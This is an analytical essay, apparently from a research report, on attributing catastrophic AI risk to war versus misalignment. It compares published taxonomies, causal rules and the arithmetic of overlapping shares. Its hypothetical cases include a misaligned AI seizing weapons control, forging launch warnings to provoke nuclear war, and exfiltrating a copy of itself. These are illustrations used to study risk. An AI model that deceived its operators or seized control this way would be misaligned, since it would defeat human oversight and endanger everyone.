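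Grey and Segerie place rivalry outside their main categories of risk. They divide risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: people in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and no single actor in systemic risks. Race dynamics belong to a separate group of "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, indifference, failures of collective action and unpredictability. An amplifier is similar to Ord's risk factor, but it can also make a catastrophe more severe. Under this scheme, the opening example is a misalignment catastrophe that a race amplified. But Grey and Segerie also write that systemic pressures can worsen misalignment by encouraging rushed deployment, so haste appears in both the main categories and the amplifiers. They accept such overlaps and say that most real risks will combine several categories.

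The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar structure. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions. A later chapter, on why the risks are hard to manage, treats competition as a market failure and notes that countries may give up safety measures that slow them down, particularly if they believe other countries are not taking them. War has no heading, so the opening example counts as a malfunction. The headings overlap, because the *Report* allows that a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, which would be both malicious use and a loss of control.

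*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) has separate headings for misaligned AI that seeks power, AI that worsens other sources of risk, and AI that worsens risk factors. Its author, Clarke, one of the researchers behind the 2020 survey of AI scenarios, counts conflict as a risk factor, but moves it to the heading for other sources if it is severe enough to cause extinction or permanent collapse, because it is then "the final blow". In the opening example the misaligned system strikes the final blow, so the example falls under misaligned power-seeking. The classification does not record the war, because its conflict heading covers only conflict that AI makes more likely or worse, and this war had nothing to do with AI when it began. When a reader suggested moving dangerous technologies to the heading for factors, Clarke defended the original arrangement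 but admitted that the boundary is fuzzy.

Shah and colleagues group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a malicious person differ from defences against a malicious system. They say their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example of a mixed case is a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. They recommend using the defences from each area involved, but leave open whether some combinations need defences of their own.

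Their test for structural risk is stricter than most. A harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Aligning the system would have prevented the opening catastrophe, which therefore seems to fall under misalignment alone. But if the government, still losing, would have deployed another rushed system a month later, and then another, aligning the first would only have delayed the disaster, which would then be structural as well. The classification depends on how many dangerous systems the war would have led the government to deploy, which nobody can observe afterwards.

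Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover only *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. They classify an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise assign it to states, institutions, individuals or AI, according to who had the intent. These five headings cover every case, and they put each case under the first heading that fits so that the categories don't overlap.

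In a variant of the opening example, the system kills almost everyone once it controls the weapons, though the government intended to kill enemy soldiers. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people, much as the law can treat unplanned deaths in an attempted murder as murder. On that reading, their scheme assigns the case to states, the first heading that fits. The AI heading also fits but comes last. If the order were reversed, the same events would count as omnicide by AI.

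Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI complicates this reading. In it, two AI systems seize power, and people who accept their rule fight a world war against people who reject it. The war kills a large part of humanity before the systems exterminate the survivors. People in that war also intended to kill, yet Critch and Tsimerman place the story under AI. They seem to classify by the intent behind the final killing, and by that standard the altered example belongs under AI too.

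Chin reviews an earlier scheme by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who divides existential risks from AI by how they unfold over time. A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The opening example is decisive if one looks at the system's refusal to obey, but it looks more accumulative if the two states had spent twenty years handing decisions to machines out of fear of each other. War could also be the final shock in an accumulative catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's division therefore does not separate war from misalignment, and it would not help an estimator divide risk between them.

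| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Where the opening example goes | Do the headings exclude each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Type of cause | AI race and rogue AIs | No |
| Chin | Type of harm and pathway, with seven further dimensions | Loss of control, with geopolitical risk behind it | No |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause: who or what is mainly responsible | Misalignment, amplified by a race | No |
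| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Cause: malice, malfunction or widespread use | Malfunctions | No |
| *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* | Pathway: what AI does or makes worse | Misaligned power-seeking | Mostly, with a fuzzy boundary between sources and factors |
| Shah and colleagues | Actor: who has bad intent | Misalignment, and perhaps structural risk | No, as they state |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Actor: who intends to kill, given one outcome | States or AI, if the system kills almost everyone | Yes, by taking the first that fits |
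| Kasirzadeh | Pathway: sudden or gradual | Decisive, unless a long handover came first | Not always, since a gradual decline can end suddenly |

None of the eight taxonomies sorts risks mainly by how bad the outcome is, although Critch and Tsimerman consider only one outcome. Theirs is the only taxonomy with an explicit rule that puts every catastrophe under one heading. Shares of risk based on it would add up to 100 percent, but the division between states and AI would partly reflect the order in which Critch and Tsimerman list them.

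### Whether rivalry is only a factor

The case for leaving rivalry off the list of sources is that rivalry does not kill people by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other for four decades without fighting a nuclear war. Rivalry kills through missiles, pathogens or machines, and a list of sources can have headings for all of these. A separate heading for rivalry would count the same catastrophes twice.

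Misalignment, like military rivalry, kills nobody by itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and people who deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. Misalignment can supply the propensity. Rivalry affects the deployment, and the *Report* lists strategic pressures among the things that shape it. If a cause is only a risk factor when it needs another condition to do harm, then misalignment is a risk factor too. So is misuse, since a terrorist needs a weapon to threaten humanity. Applied consistently, this criterion would leave only weapons and machines as sources of risk.

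The reply has a weak point, because a system might escape during testing, before anyone has decided to deploy it. Even then, people chose to build and run the system, and a rivalry may have made them do so sooner.

A better reason for treating the two differently is that a misaligned system with harmful goals can steer towards the catastrophe. If officers block its first route to the weapons, it can look for another. Rival governments, by contrast, would both prefer to avoid a loss of control. This difference matters to anyone designing defences, since a defence that works against carelessness may fail against a capable opponent. But it does not show that misalignment contributes more risk. The difference is also smaller in war than in peacetime rivalry, because armies at war do set out to kill people.

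Rivalry also contributes to many kinds of catastrophe, which is a good reason to call it a factor. Suppose that of 100 catastrophes, 50 come from misaligned AI, 30 from engineered pandemics and 20 from nuclear war. Without military rivalry, 20 of the misalignment catastrophes, 15 of the pandemics and all the nuclear wars would not have happened. A list of these three sources would show misalignment as the largest, at 50 percent, and would leave out rivalry. Yet removing rivalry would prevent 55 catastrophes, more than removing misalignment would. Calling rivalry "only a factor" is therefore misleading, since a factor can matter more than the largest source.

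Ord warns that because almost anything bears on existential risk in some way, people may use the idea of risk factors to justify work they already wanted to do. To show that rivalry deserves attention as a factor, researchers have to estimate the size of its effect and show that somebody could reduce it. A diplomat may change very little by trying to reduce rivalry in general, but negotiating a minimum testing period for military AI would act directly on the step that produces joint cases.

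The disagreement is partly about words. Chin uses a published standard's definition of a "risk source", an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. Military rivalry clearly meets this definition in combination with a misaligned system. It also fits Ord's description of an existential risk if it could itself destroy humanity's potential. War could do so with nuclear weapons, so it is a source in some catastrophes and a factor in others.

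### How the question decides the label

An engineer and a foreign minister would label the opening example differently, each naming the cause they could change. The engineer, asking what technical work would have prevented it, will call it a misalignment catastrophe and treat the war as background. The minister, asking what a peace settlement would have achieved, will call it a war catastrophe. Shah and colleagues take roughly the engineer's view. They leave structural risks out of their paper because these often need new norms or institutions, which one AI developer can't easily create.

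The labels "source" and "factor" can also be reversed. Suppose a misaligned system running one state's early-warning network in peacetime invents reports of an enemy launch, because a war would leave people less able to interfere with it. The officers believe the reports and fire their missiles, the other side fires back, and the exchange destroys civilization. If rivalry is only a factor because something else does the killing, then misalignment is the factor here and war is the source, since missiles that people launched on purpose did the killing. Clarke's rule about the final blow would also put the case under the heading for technologies such as nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues would still call it misalignment, because the system knowingly caused harm that its developers did not intend.

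## Rules for assigning a catastrophe to war or to misalignment

An estimator could write down Clarke's test of the final blow in advance and apply it to every catastrophe. At least five other rules have a serious argument behind them. The rules mostly agree about catastrophes with a single cause, so it is more useful to compare them on cases that mix war and AI in different ways.

1. Hot war: As in the opening example, a government at war puts a misaligned system in command before its engineers have finished testing it, and the system takes over.
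2. Peacetime rivalry: Two states never fight, but one fears the other enough to deploy the same system in the same haste, and the system takes over.
3. Provoked war: As in the early-warning example, a misaligned system forges reports of an enemy launch in peacetime. Officers on both sides fire nuclear missiles, and the nuclear winter that follows kills everyone.
4. Early arrival: War leads a government to deploy a misaligned system in 2038, and it takes over. Without the war, the government would have deployed the same system in 2040 with its goals still undetected, and it would have taken over then.
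5. Obedient AI: In a war, AI systems carry out every order as their commanders intend. Each side answers the other's attacks with larger ones until a nuclear winter kills everyone.

### Six rules and the case for each

The *proximate cause* rule assigns a catastrophe to the last decisive cause before it. Every catastrophe has only one last step, so none is counted twice, and investigators usually know more about that step than about anything earlier. The hot-war case counts as misalignment because the takeover came last. The provoked war counts as war because officers deliberately fired the missiles.

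A lawyer might reverse that second verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking tradition let a later person's act displace an earlier cause only under strict conditions, including that the later person acted without coercion and without a motive that the first party supplied. The officers fired because the system had convinced them that missiles were on the way. If judges treated the system like a human deceiver, the deception would remain the cause and the case would count as misalignment. The rule therefore needs to define "decisive", which could mean the last step of any kind or the last free choice.

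The *initiating cause* rule counts a catastrophe under the event that began the chain. Its appeal is that preventing the first event prevents everything that follows from it. Under this rule, the hot-war case counts as war and the provoked war as misalignment. But the rule works only if people agree on where a chain begins. The system in the hot-war case may have acquired its goals in training, before the fighting started. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, adapts a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy that records whether an AI became dangerous before or after deployment. By that measure, the hot-war system would have been dangerous before anyone hurried it into use. In the provoked war, the forged warning was believable only because the two states already feared each other, so that chain could also be said to begin with their rivalry.

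A third option is to count a catastrophe under war if *war appears anywhere in the chain*. This requires no speculation about what would otherwise have happened, and it includes the indirect damage that estimators tend to miss, but it also includes a great deal else. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the runway. By the same logic, everyone who died in that collision was a victim of terrorism, which few people would say. An estimator could equally count a catastrophe under misalignment if misalignment appears anywhere in the chain. Four of the five cases would then count as misalignment, and neither version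 of the rule gives a reason to prefer it to the other.

The *counterfactual test* assigns a catastrophe to war if peace would have prevented it. This applies Ord's button to one catastrophe at a time. An estimator can apply the same test to misalignment. In the hot-war case, removing either the war or the misalignment would have prevented the catastrophe, so it counts under both headings.

Lawyers have long known that the test, on its own, counts too many things as causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a railway wrongly delays a train, and a flood strikes the train much later and much further down the track. Without the delay the flood would have missed the train, but the delay did not make floods more dangerous to trains. A common fix is to require that a cause also made that kind of harm more likely. In war-accelerated misalignment, the war meets this requirement because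 haste makes testers more likely to miss a fault. A war that merely moved a system's launch to a day when its supervisors happened to be ill would not meet it.

Under the *intent* rule, a catastrophe is assigned to whoever meant harm. The argument for this rule is that malice and carelessness require different defences. In the hot-war case only the system meant to seize power, so the case counts as misalignment. In the provoked war both the system and the officers meant harm. The obedient-AI case depends on how much harm the commanders must have intended. They meant to kill enemy soldiers, which is enough for Critch and Tsimerman, but nobody meant to kill everyone, so on a strict reading the deaths of eight billion people would fall under no heading.

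Finally, under the *remedy* rule, a catastrophe counts under the heading whose remedy would have prevented it, or the cheapest such remedy if there are several. This is the most direct rule, since people mostly want risk shares in order to decide what to fund. It also has a precedent in law. Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (2005), an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, describes Richard Posner's proposal to hold responsible whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. But in the hot-war case, either peace or alignment would have prevented the catastrophe, so the estimator has to know what each costs to choose between them. Those costs are a large part of what the funder hoped to learn from the shares.

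The verdicts, with each rule applied literally, are as follows.

| Rule | Hot war | Peacetime rivalry | Provoked war | Early arrival | Obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | Misalignment | Misalignment | War | Misalignment | War |
| Initiating cause | War | War if that includes rivalry, otherwise no heading | Misalignment | War | War |
| War anywhere in the chain | War | War if that includes rivalry, otherwise misalignment | War | War | War |
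| Counterfactual test | Both | Both if war includes rivalry, otherwise misalignment | Both | Both in a forecast to 2039, misalignment in a forecast to 2100 | War |
| Intent | Misalignment | Misalignment | Both | Misalignment | War, or no heading |
| Remedy | Depends on cost | Depends on cost | Depends on cost | Misalignment | War |

Only the obedient-AI case gets nearly the same classification under every rule. Even there, a critic could object that the leaders did not want to die, so a system that served their deeper wishes would have warned them or refused. On that view, obedience was itself a failure of alignment, and the catastrophe should be assigned to both war and misalignment. The objection has some force, but it stretches "misalignment" to cover a system that pursues exactly the goals in its orders, however foolish the orders.

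### A catastrophe that was coming anyway

The early-arrival case is hard because the peacetime schedule would have led to the same end. Philosophers and lawyers call an outcome *overdetermined* when more than one sufficient cause was present or on its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two types. In one, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In the other, called preemption, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Early arrival is a case of preemption, because people have already lost control by 2040.

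Whether the catastrophe would have happened without the war depends on the period the question covers. A panel that met at the start of 2035 to forecast the next five years would have to count the war as a cause, because without it those five years would have passed safely. A panel forecasting to 2100 would not, even if it agreed with the first about every event, because without the war the takeover would still have happened by 2100. This matters when comparing published figures, because poppinfresh's estimates run to 2100, while Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the next five years.

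Courts deal with preemption by asking whether an act made the harm happen earlier than it otherwise would have. They need some such rule because every murder victim would have died eventually. By this standard, the war is a cause of the takeover whatever the forecast period. Some lawyers go further and ask whether the harm would have happened exactly where, when and how it did without the act. This test also makes the war a cause, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that with enough detail everything becomes a cause of everything else. The weather on the day of deployment would then also count as a cause of the takeover.

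How much the two years matter depends on why one thinks the catastrophe is bad. Someone concerned with the loss to people now alive has a reason to record the war's contribution, because two more years would have given eight billion people up to 16 billion years of life under their own control. Someone who mainly regrets the loss of every later generation can reasonably ignore that contribution, because to them a takeover in 2038 is hardly worse than one in 2040.

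The case also assumes that the extra two years would have made no difference, which a real estimator could not know. Suppose that in peacetime the engineers would have had a 10 percent chance each year of finding the fault, or 19 percent over the two years. Of 100 such catastrophes, peace would then have prevented 19, and the war would only have brought forward the other 81, although nobody could tell which were which. Courts sometimes reason in a similar way when they cannot establish what would have happened, asking whether the harm would have been less likely without the act.

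The counterfactual test double counts a catastrophe in the hot-war case, but it omits one when two independent causes would each have been enough, as with merging fires. Suppose that a nuclear war breaks out on the same day that an unrelated AI system takes over, and that either would have ended civilization alone. Removing only the war or only the misalignment would not have prevented the catastrophe, so under the test it counts toward neither share. An estimator who uses the test has to check for both errors.

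To handle such cases, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result, even if another such set existed. On the day of the double disaster, the war belongs to one sufficient set and the misaligned system to another, so both are causes. In the early-arrival case, the war is a cause because it belongs to the set that was complete in 2038. The peacetime schedule is not a cause because its set was never complete, as there was nothing left to take over by 2040.

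The NESS test gives more sensible answers than the simple counterfactual test, but it is harder to use in a forecast because it depends on reliable generalizations about which conditions are enough to produce which results. Honoré reports the objection that such generalizations are mostly available for physical processes and rarely for human decisions. For example, fire reliably burns dry timber, but nobody knows whether a losing war, an impatient government and an available system are together enough to produce a rushed deployment.

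### When misalignment starts the war

In the provoked war, misalignment comes first and the war follows, so the proximate and initiating cause rules reverse the verdicts they give in the hot-war case. The two rules always disagree about a chain with war at one end and misalignment at the other. Someone who prefers the proximate cause rule because it assigns the hot-war case to misalignment has to accept that it assigns the provoked war to war, even though an AI deliberately started it.

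A misaligned system could also cause a war even if war is not its goal. Suppose a government trains a negotiating system to win concessions, and the system learns to value them more than peace, which its makers assumed it would preserve. It recommends a harder position each month and keeps winning concessions until the rival state attacks. The system forges nothing and has no plan to seize power, so an investigator might easily record the result as an ordinary war that followed failed talks.

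Causation can also run in both directions within one catastrophe. For example, an AI system developed in a hurry malfunctions and shuts down part of a rival's power grid. The rival mistakes this for an attack and goes to war. Both sides then cut testing of their next systems, and one of those systems takes over. An estimator who starts at the outbreak of war sees war leading to misalignment. One who starts at the power cut sees an AI failure leading to war, and one who asks why the first system was hurried finds military rivalry. All three starting points are real, and the initiating cause rule does not determine which is right.

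A category for joint cases needs to cover both misaligned systems that war hurried into use and wars that a misaligned system provokes. If it leaves out those wars, some assessors will classify them under war and others perhaps under misalignment.

### One cause of death, several causes of a crash

Other fields have had to classify events with many causes for much longer, and two of them chose opposite methods. Since 1948, the international rules for mortality statistics have required a single *underlying cause* for each death. The World Health Organization's page *Cause of death* defines this as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death" or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. If a man falls, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, the fall is recorded as the underlying cause.

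This is the initiating cause rule. Whether it assigns the hot-war case to war depends on how one reads the case. If a soldier dies from an infected bullet wound, the death counts as one from violence, because the violence produced the injury. A refugee who dies of cholera in a wartime camp counts as a cholera death, even if the war destroyed the water supply, because the chain on a death certificate begins with a disease or an injury. The hot-war case is closer to the cholera death, because the war removed a protection against a danger that had a separate origin.

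The medical rule works because doctors record the rest of the causal chain on the certificate, so choosing one cause for the tables does not erase the others. It also works because WHO publishes the selection rules and offers software that applies them and shows each step, so two countries with the same certificate can get the same answer. People who estimate AI risk have neither a shared form nor an agreed list of which conditions can lead to which.

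Aviation investigators usually record every category that applies to an accident. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), if an engine fails and the crew then loses control, investigators record both the engine failure and the loss of control. The percentages of accidents in each category can therefore add up to more than 100. The stated reason for the rule is that the codes exist to prevent accidents, so investigators should examine every relevant element.

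The rules contain two exceptions that could be useful for AI. If a mechanical failure directly causes the loss of control, investigators code only the failure, but if control is lost after a less severe failure, they code both. Under similar rules, the provoked war would count as misalignment alone if the forged warning set off an automatic launch, and as both misalignment and war if officers considered the warning and chose to fire.

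The other exception is fire after impact, which investigators may record only alongside whatever caused the impact. Military haste could have a similar code, which an estimator would add to a misalignment catastrophe but never enter by itself. That would record haste's contribution without treating it as an alternative to misalignment. War would still need a full category, as it has in aviation, where ICAO lists acts of war among security events. Grey and Segerie mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit a single category. This suggests that coding several causes would often be the more natural method for AI too.

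### Why people name one cause

Most people still want to know what *the* cause was. *A Disease by any other Name*, a paper on classifying diseases, credits Hesslow with separating two problems within this question. Causal connection is the problem of finding out which factors were causes, and causal selection is the problem of choosing which of them to name. Two estimators who agree about every event in the hot-war case have already solved the problem of connection, so they disagree only about selection.

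Hesslow's own answer was that explaining an event means comparing it with something that did not happen. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) illustrates this with the atomic bombing of Japan. People who ask why the United States dropped the bomb usually mean why it did so rather than win by conventional means, and the usual answer is that it wanted to avoid a very costly campaign. The war between the two countries was just as necessary for the bombing, but it is common to both alternatives, so nobody mentions it. If the question is why the United States bombed Japan in 1945 and not North Korea in 1951, the answer becomes that it feared nuclear retaliation in 1951.

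In the hot-war case, too, the cause an investigator names depends on the comparison. Suppose the army deployed ten rushed systems and only one took over. An investigator asked why that one did will point to its goals, since the war was common to all ten. Now suppose a neutral country had an identical system, finished the tests and found the fault. An investigator asked why the system took over in one country and not the other will point to the war. Both answers are correct, but an estimator who reports either one without its comparison gives an incomplete answer.

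Honoré and his co-author H. L. A. Hart thought people find an explanation most persuasive when it points to something abnormal or to a deliberate act meant to bring the result about. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes from recent psychological experiments that both principles accurately describe how people judge causes.

Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews an experiment in which participants read about an office where administrative staff may take pens from the secretary's desk but professors may not. A member of each group takes one, and the secretary then has no pen to write down an important message. Participants rated the professor's action as more of a cause, although both actions were equally necessary. When a result needs two conditions, people also name the rarer one as the cause, as when they attribute a forest fire to lightning rather than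 dry leaves.

When a catastrophe needs both war and misalignment, experts should tend to blame whichever is more unusual. They would tend to blame the misaligned machine in a decade of constant wars, and the war in a long peace with many faulty machines. Changes in the rules should matter too. Skipping a safety test looks like the cause of whatever follows if officers are forbidden to do it, but it looks normal and attracts less blame once a government tells them to waive tests that slow deployment. A survey that asks for the main cause will therefore partly measure what its respondents think unusual.

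The pattern reverses when either condition would have been enough alone, as when the nuclear war and the unrelated takeover happen on the same day, and people tend to name the more normal cause. An expert who credited the rarer cause in the hot-war case and the more common one in this case would be following ordinary judgment both times, but the resulting shares would be very hard to interpret.

Woodward thinks the philosopher David Lewis went too far in dismissing such choices as "invidious discrimination" among causes, about which Lewis said he had nothing to say. The choices follow regular patterns, and some serve a purpose, such as identifying the best place to intervene. This supports the remedy rule as a reason for naming one cause. It does not show that people apply the rule well, and Woodward accepts that they sometimes pick causes that do not serve the goal.

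### Coding each stage separately

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an extinction by how it started, how it grew to a global scale, and how it reached everyone, instead of assigning it a single cause. They call these stages *origin*, *scaling* and *endgame*, and match them to prevention, response and resilience, their three layers of defence. In one of their examples, a false alarm leads to nuclear war. The origin is an accident. The war scales by *leverage*, meaning that a few large steps multiply the damage, because a handful of people can set off a whole nuclear arsenal. The endgame is a *habitat* risk, since nuclear winter destroys the conditions people need to live. A conventional war that turns nuclear, after which a weakened humanity never recovers, has a different origin and endgame, although nuclear weapons are central to both cases.

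The scheme covers only extinction, but three of the five test cases end in a takeover. If the system then kills everyone in those cases, their codes are roughly as follows. In an *agency* risk, somebody or something deliberately tries to reach every survivor. The last column is an addition based on Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' separate account of conditions that weaken the defences.

| Case | Origin | Scaling | Endgame | What war or rivalry weakened |
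|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot war | Accident | Leverage | Agency | Prevention, by cutting tests |
| Peacetime rivalry | Accident | Leverage | Agency | Prevention, by cutting tests |
| Provoked war | Accident | Leverage | Habitat | Response, by making the false warning believable |
| Early arrival | Accident | Leverage | Agency | Nothing that would have held |
| Obedient AI | Conflict | Leverage | Habitat | Nothing, since the war is the origin |

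Some of these codes are open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues coded an AI that kills people to protect its goals as an *unseen* risk, because in 2020 nobody knew of an algorithm that would behave that way. Developers now test for such behaviour, so a government that skips the tests has foreseen the danger, and "accident" fits better. A race that both sides know to be dangerous also resembles Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' *commons* risk, in which many people knowingly cause harm because they cannot coordinate.

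Without the last column, the hot-war, rivalry and early-arrival cases would have identical codes, and none would record the war. This is the main weakness of the original three stages for this purpose. Their main strength is that they separate the hot war from the provoked war without requiring a decision about which is "really" about AI. In the hot war, the misaligned system hunts the survivors at the end, while in the provoked war it acts only at the start and the weather kills the survivors.

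Dividing a catastrophe into stages also weakens the case for seeking a single best remedy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as the product of the probabilities that each of three layers fails. Halving any of them halves the risk, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to halve, then move on to another layer once the cheap improvements run out. They conclude that with a large enough budget, it is usually best to fund all three. A funder who followed this advice would not need a rule that credits each catastrophe to a single remedy.

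### Which rules settle the dispute

A rule is stable if people who agree about the events must also agree about the label. The counterfactual test meets this standard once the estimator has fixed the end date and said what would replace the war, such as an uneasy peace or no rivalry at all. The test requires a guess about events that never happened, but evidence can improve that guess. The drawback is that a catastrophe that required both war and misalignment gets both labels.

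The rule that assigns a catastrophe to war if war appears anywhere in the causal chain is also stable, provided that the estimator says whether rivalry counts as war. It is stable only because it stipulates that war takes priority. An estimator who instead recorded both war and misalignment wherever they appeared would be using something close to the aviation method, which is much easier to defend.

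The proximate cause rule is the best choice for someone who must give each catastrophe exactly one label. It is stable once a definition is added for cases in which a machine deceives the people who act last. However, it counts none of the hot-war case as war risk, although that is the kind of catastrophe someone estimating war risk would most want to know about.

Under the other three rules, people who disagreed about the label will disagree about something else. Under the initiating cause rule, they will disagree about where the chain began, a question that medicine needed an international agreement and a detailed rulebook to settle for deaths. Under the intent rule, they will argue about what the commanders intended and whether a machine can have intentions. Under the remedy rule, they will argue about how much it would take to achieve peace or alignment. That last argument is worth having,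 but people should have it openly, with figures for both, before anyone builds the answer into a risk share.

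## The arithmetic of overlapping risk shares

Two estimators can agree on every probability and still publish shares of AI risk for war that differ by a factor of four. The example below shows how, using invented numbers chosen only to keep the sums easy.

In this world the century could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, and war breaks out in 200 of them. A misaligned system takes over in 15 percent of the futures with a war and 5 percent of the futures without one. In another 5 percent of the futures with a war, people cause the catastrophe and no misaligned system plays a part.

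| | Futures | Misaligned takeover | Human war catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 200 | 30 | 10 | 160 |
| Peace | 800 | 40 | 0 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 10 | 920 |

Catastrophes happen in 80 of the 1,000 futures, so the total risk is 8 percent. Peacetime takeover accounts for 4 percentage points, wartime takeover for 3 and war alone for 1. For simplicity, no future contains two catastrophes, and military rivalry without fighting has no effect of its own.

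If the 200 futures with a war had stayed peaceful, a misaligned system would have taken over in 5 percent of them, which is 10. So 10 of the 30 wartime takeovers would have happened without the war, and the other 20 would not. Nobody looking at the 30 afterwards could tell which were which. Doctors have the same difficulty. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a smoker's lung cancer generally has no feature that proves tobacco caused it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the number of people killed by smoking by comparing the population with a hypothetical one that smokes less, because they can't count them from death certificates.

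Three of the rules give war's share by simple division. Under the proximate cause rule, war's share is the 10 catastrophes that people caused themselves, or 12.5 percent of the 80. Counting every catastrophe in which war was present gives 40, or 50 percent. The counterfactual test counts the catastrophes that peace would prevent. Without war, takeovers would happen in 5 percent of all 1,000 futures, leaving 50 catastrophes instead of 80. That is 30 fewer, so war's attributable fraction is 37.5 percent. The Shapley share, 25 percent, takes a longer calculation.

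### Adding up two specialists' figures

Suppose two specialists each study one source of AI risk. The misalignment specialist counts every takeover, in war or peace, and publishes 7 percent. The war specialist counts every catastrophe that happens during a war and publishes 4 percent. Both figures are right, but their sum of 11 percent counts the 3 points of wartime takeover twice. The correct total is 8 percent, so the sum is more than a third too high.

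A more careful reader might treat the two figures as independent probabilities and work out the chance that at least one catastrophe happens:

1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.107

The result, 10.7 percent, is barely better. The formula subtracts only the overlap that two unrelated events would have by chance, which is 7 percent of 4 percent, or 0.28 points. The real overlap is 3 points, about eleven times as large, because each wartime takeover is a single event that both specialists counted.

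The correct total is 7 + 4 − 3, or 8 percent. Calculating it requires the size of the overlap, which neither specialist published. Without it, a reader can say only that the total lies between 7 percent, if every war catastrophe were also a takeover, and 11 percent, if none were. If the war specialist reports only the 3 points that peace would prevent, the sum of the two figures falls from 11 to 10 percent but still counts 2 points twice.

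Estimates can just as easily omit the overlap. A misalignment specialist who assumes ordinary peacetime development will publish 4 percent, and a war specialist who studies only what people do to each other will publish 1 percent. Each assumes the other has covered wartime takeovers, so the total comes to 5 percent and leaves out 3 of the 8 points.

| How the reader gets the total | Total risk | Misalignment's share | War's share |
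|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | 11% | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Combining as independent | 10.7% | 65.3% | 37.3% |
| Omission | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Correct, with the overlap separate | 8% | 50% without war | 12.5% without misalignment |

In the correct row, the remaining 37.5 percent is wartime takeover. The shares under double counting and under omission each add up to 100 percent, so neither error shows in the totals. The double-counted share for war, 36.4 percent, is close to war's attributable fraction only by coincidence.

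Both errors also distort the shares of sources unrelated to war or misalignment. If an engineered pandemic causes the catastrophe in 20 additional futures, the true total is 10 percent and pandemics account for 20 percent of it. Double counting raises the total to 13 percent and lowers the pandemics' share to 15.4 percent. Omission lowers the total to 7 percent and raises their share to 28.6 percent. Someone deciding whether to fund vaccine research would see a share nearly twice as large with omission as with double counting, even though the estimated risk from pandemics is 2 percent in both cases.

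### Levin's formula

Epidemiologists have used attributable fractions since the early 1950s, when Doll, Cornfield and Levin each proposed the idea, according to Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*. Levin's formula needs only two numbers, the proportion of people exposed to a cause (*p*) and how many times more likely the disease is among them than among everyone else (the relative risk, *RR*):

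attributable fraction = *p* × (*RR* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p* × (*RR* − 1))

In the invented world, a fifth of the futures include a war. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in a future with a war and 5 percent in one without, so the relative risk is 4. The formula gives 0.2 × 3 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 percent.

A second version of the formula multiplies the proportion of *cases* that had the exposure by (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*. War was present in half of the catastrophes, and three-quarters of those were in excess of the number expected in peacetime, so the result is again 37.5 percent. This version shows how two of the rules are related, since the attributable fraction is the share of catastrophes in which war was present, minus those that would have happened anyway.

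The Hordaland study, a survey of 4,270 people in a Norwegian county, is a real example. It included 1,239 people who had worked with dust or gas. Of these, 13.9 percent had a chronic cough, compared with 7.1 percent of the rest, a relative risk of 1.97. By Levin's formula, 21.9 percent of the chronic cough is attributable to dust and gas.

That calculation is reliable only if nothing else makes both the exposure and the disease more likely. For example, dusty jobs might attract more smokers. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, warn that the formula gives the true fraction only in special circumstances, such as when no common cause exists. Military rivalry is an obvious common cause of war and AI catastrophe.

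The effect appears if 500 futures in the invented world are tense, 500 are calm, and all 200 wars happen in tense ones. Catastrophes happen in 24 of the 300 tense futures that stay at peace, which is 8 percent, and in 16 of the 500 calm ones. The totals for war and peace are the same as before, so Levin's formula still gives 37.5 percent. But preventing a war now produces a tense peace with an 8 percent risk. Without war, the 200 futures that had wars would have 16 catastrophes instead of 40. That is 24 fewer out of a total of 80, so war's true attributable fraction is 30 percent.

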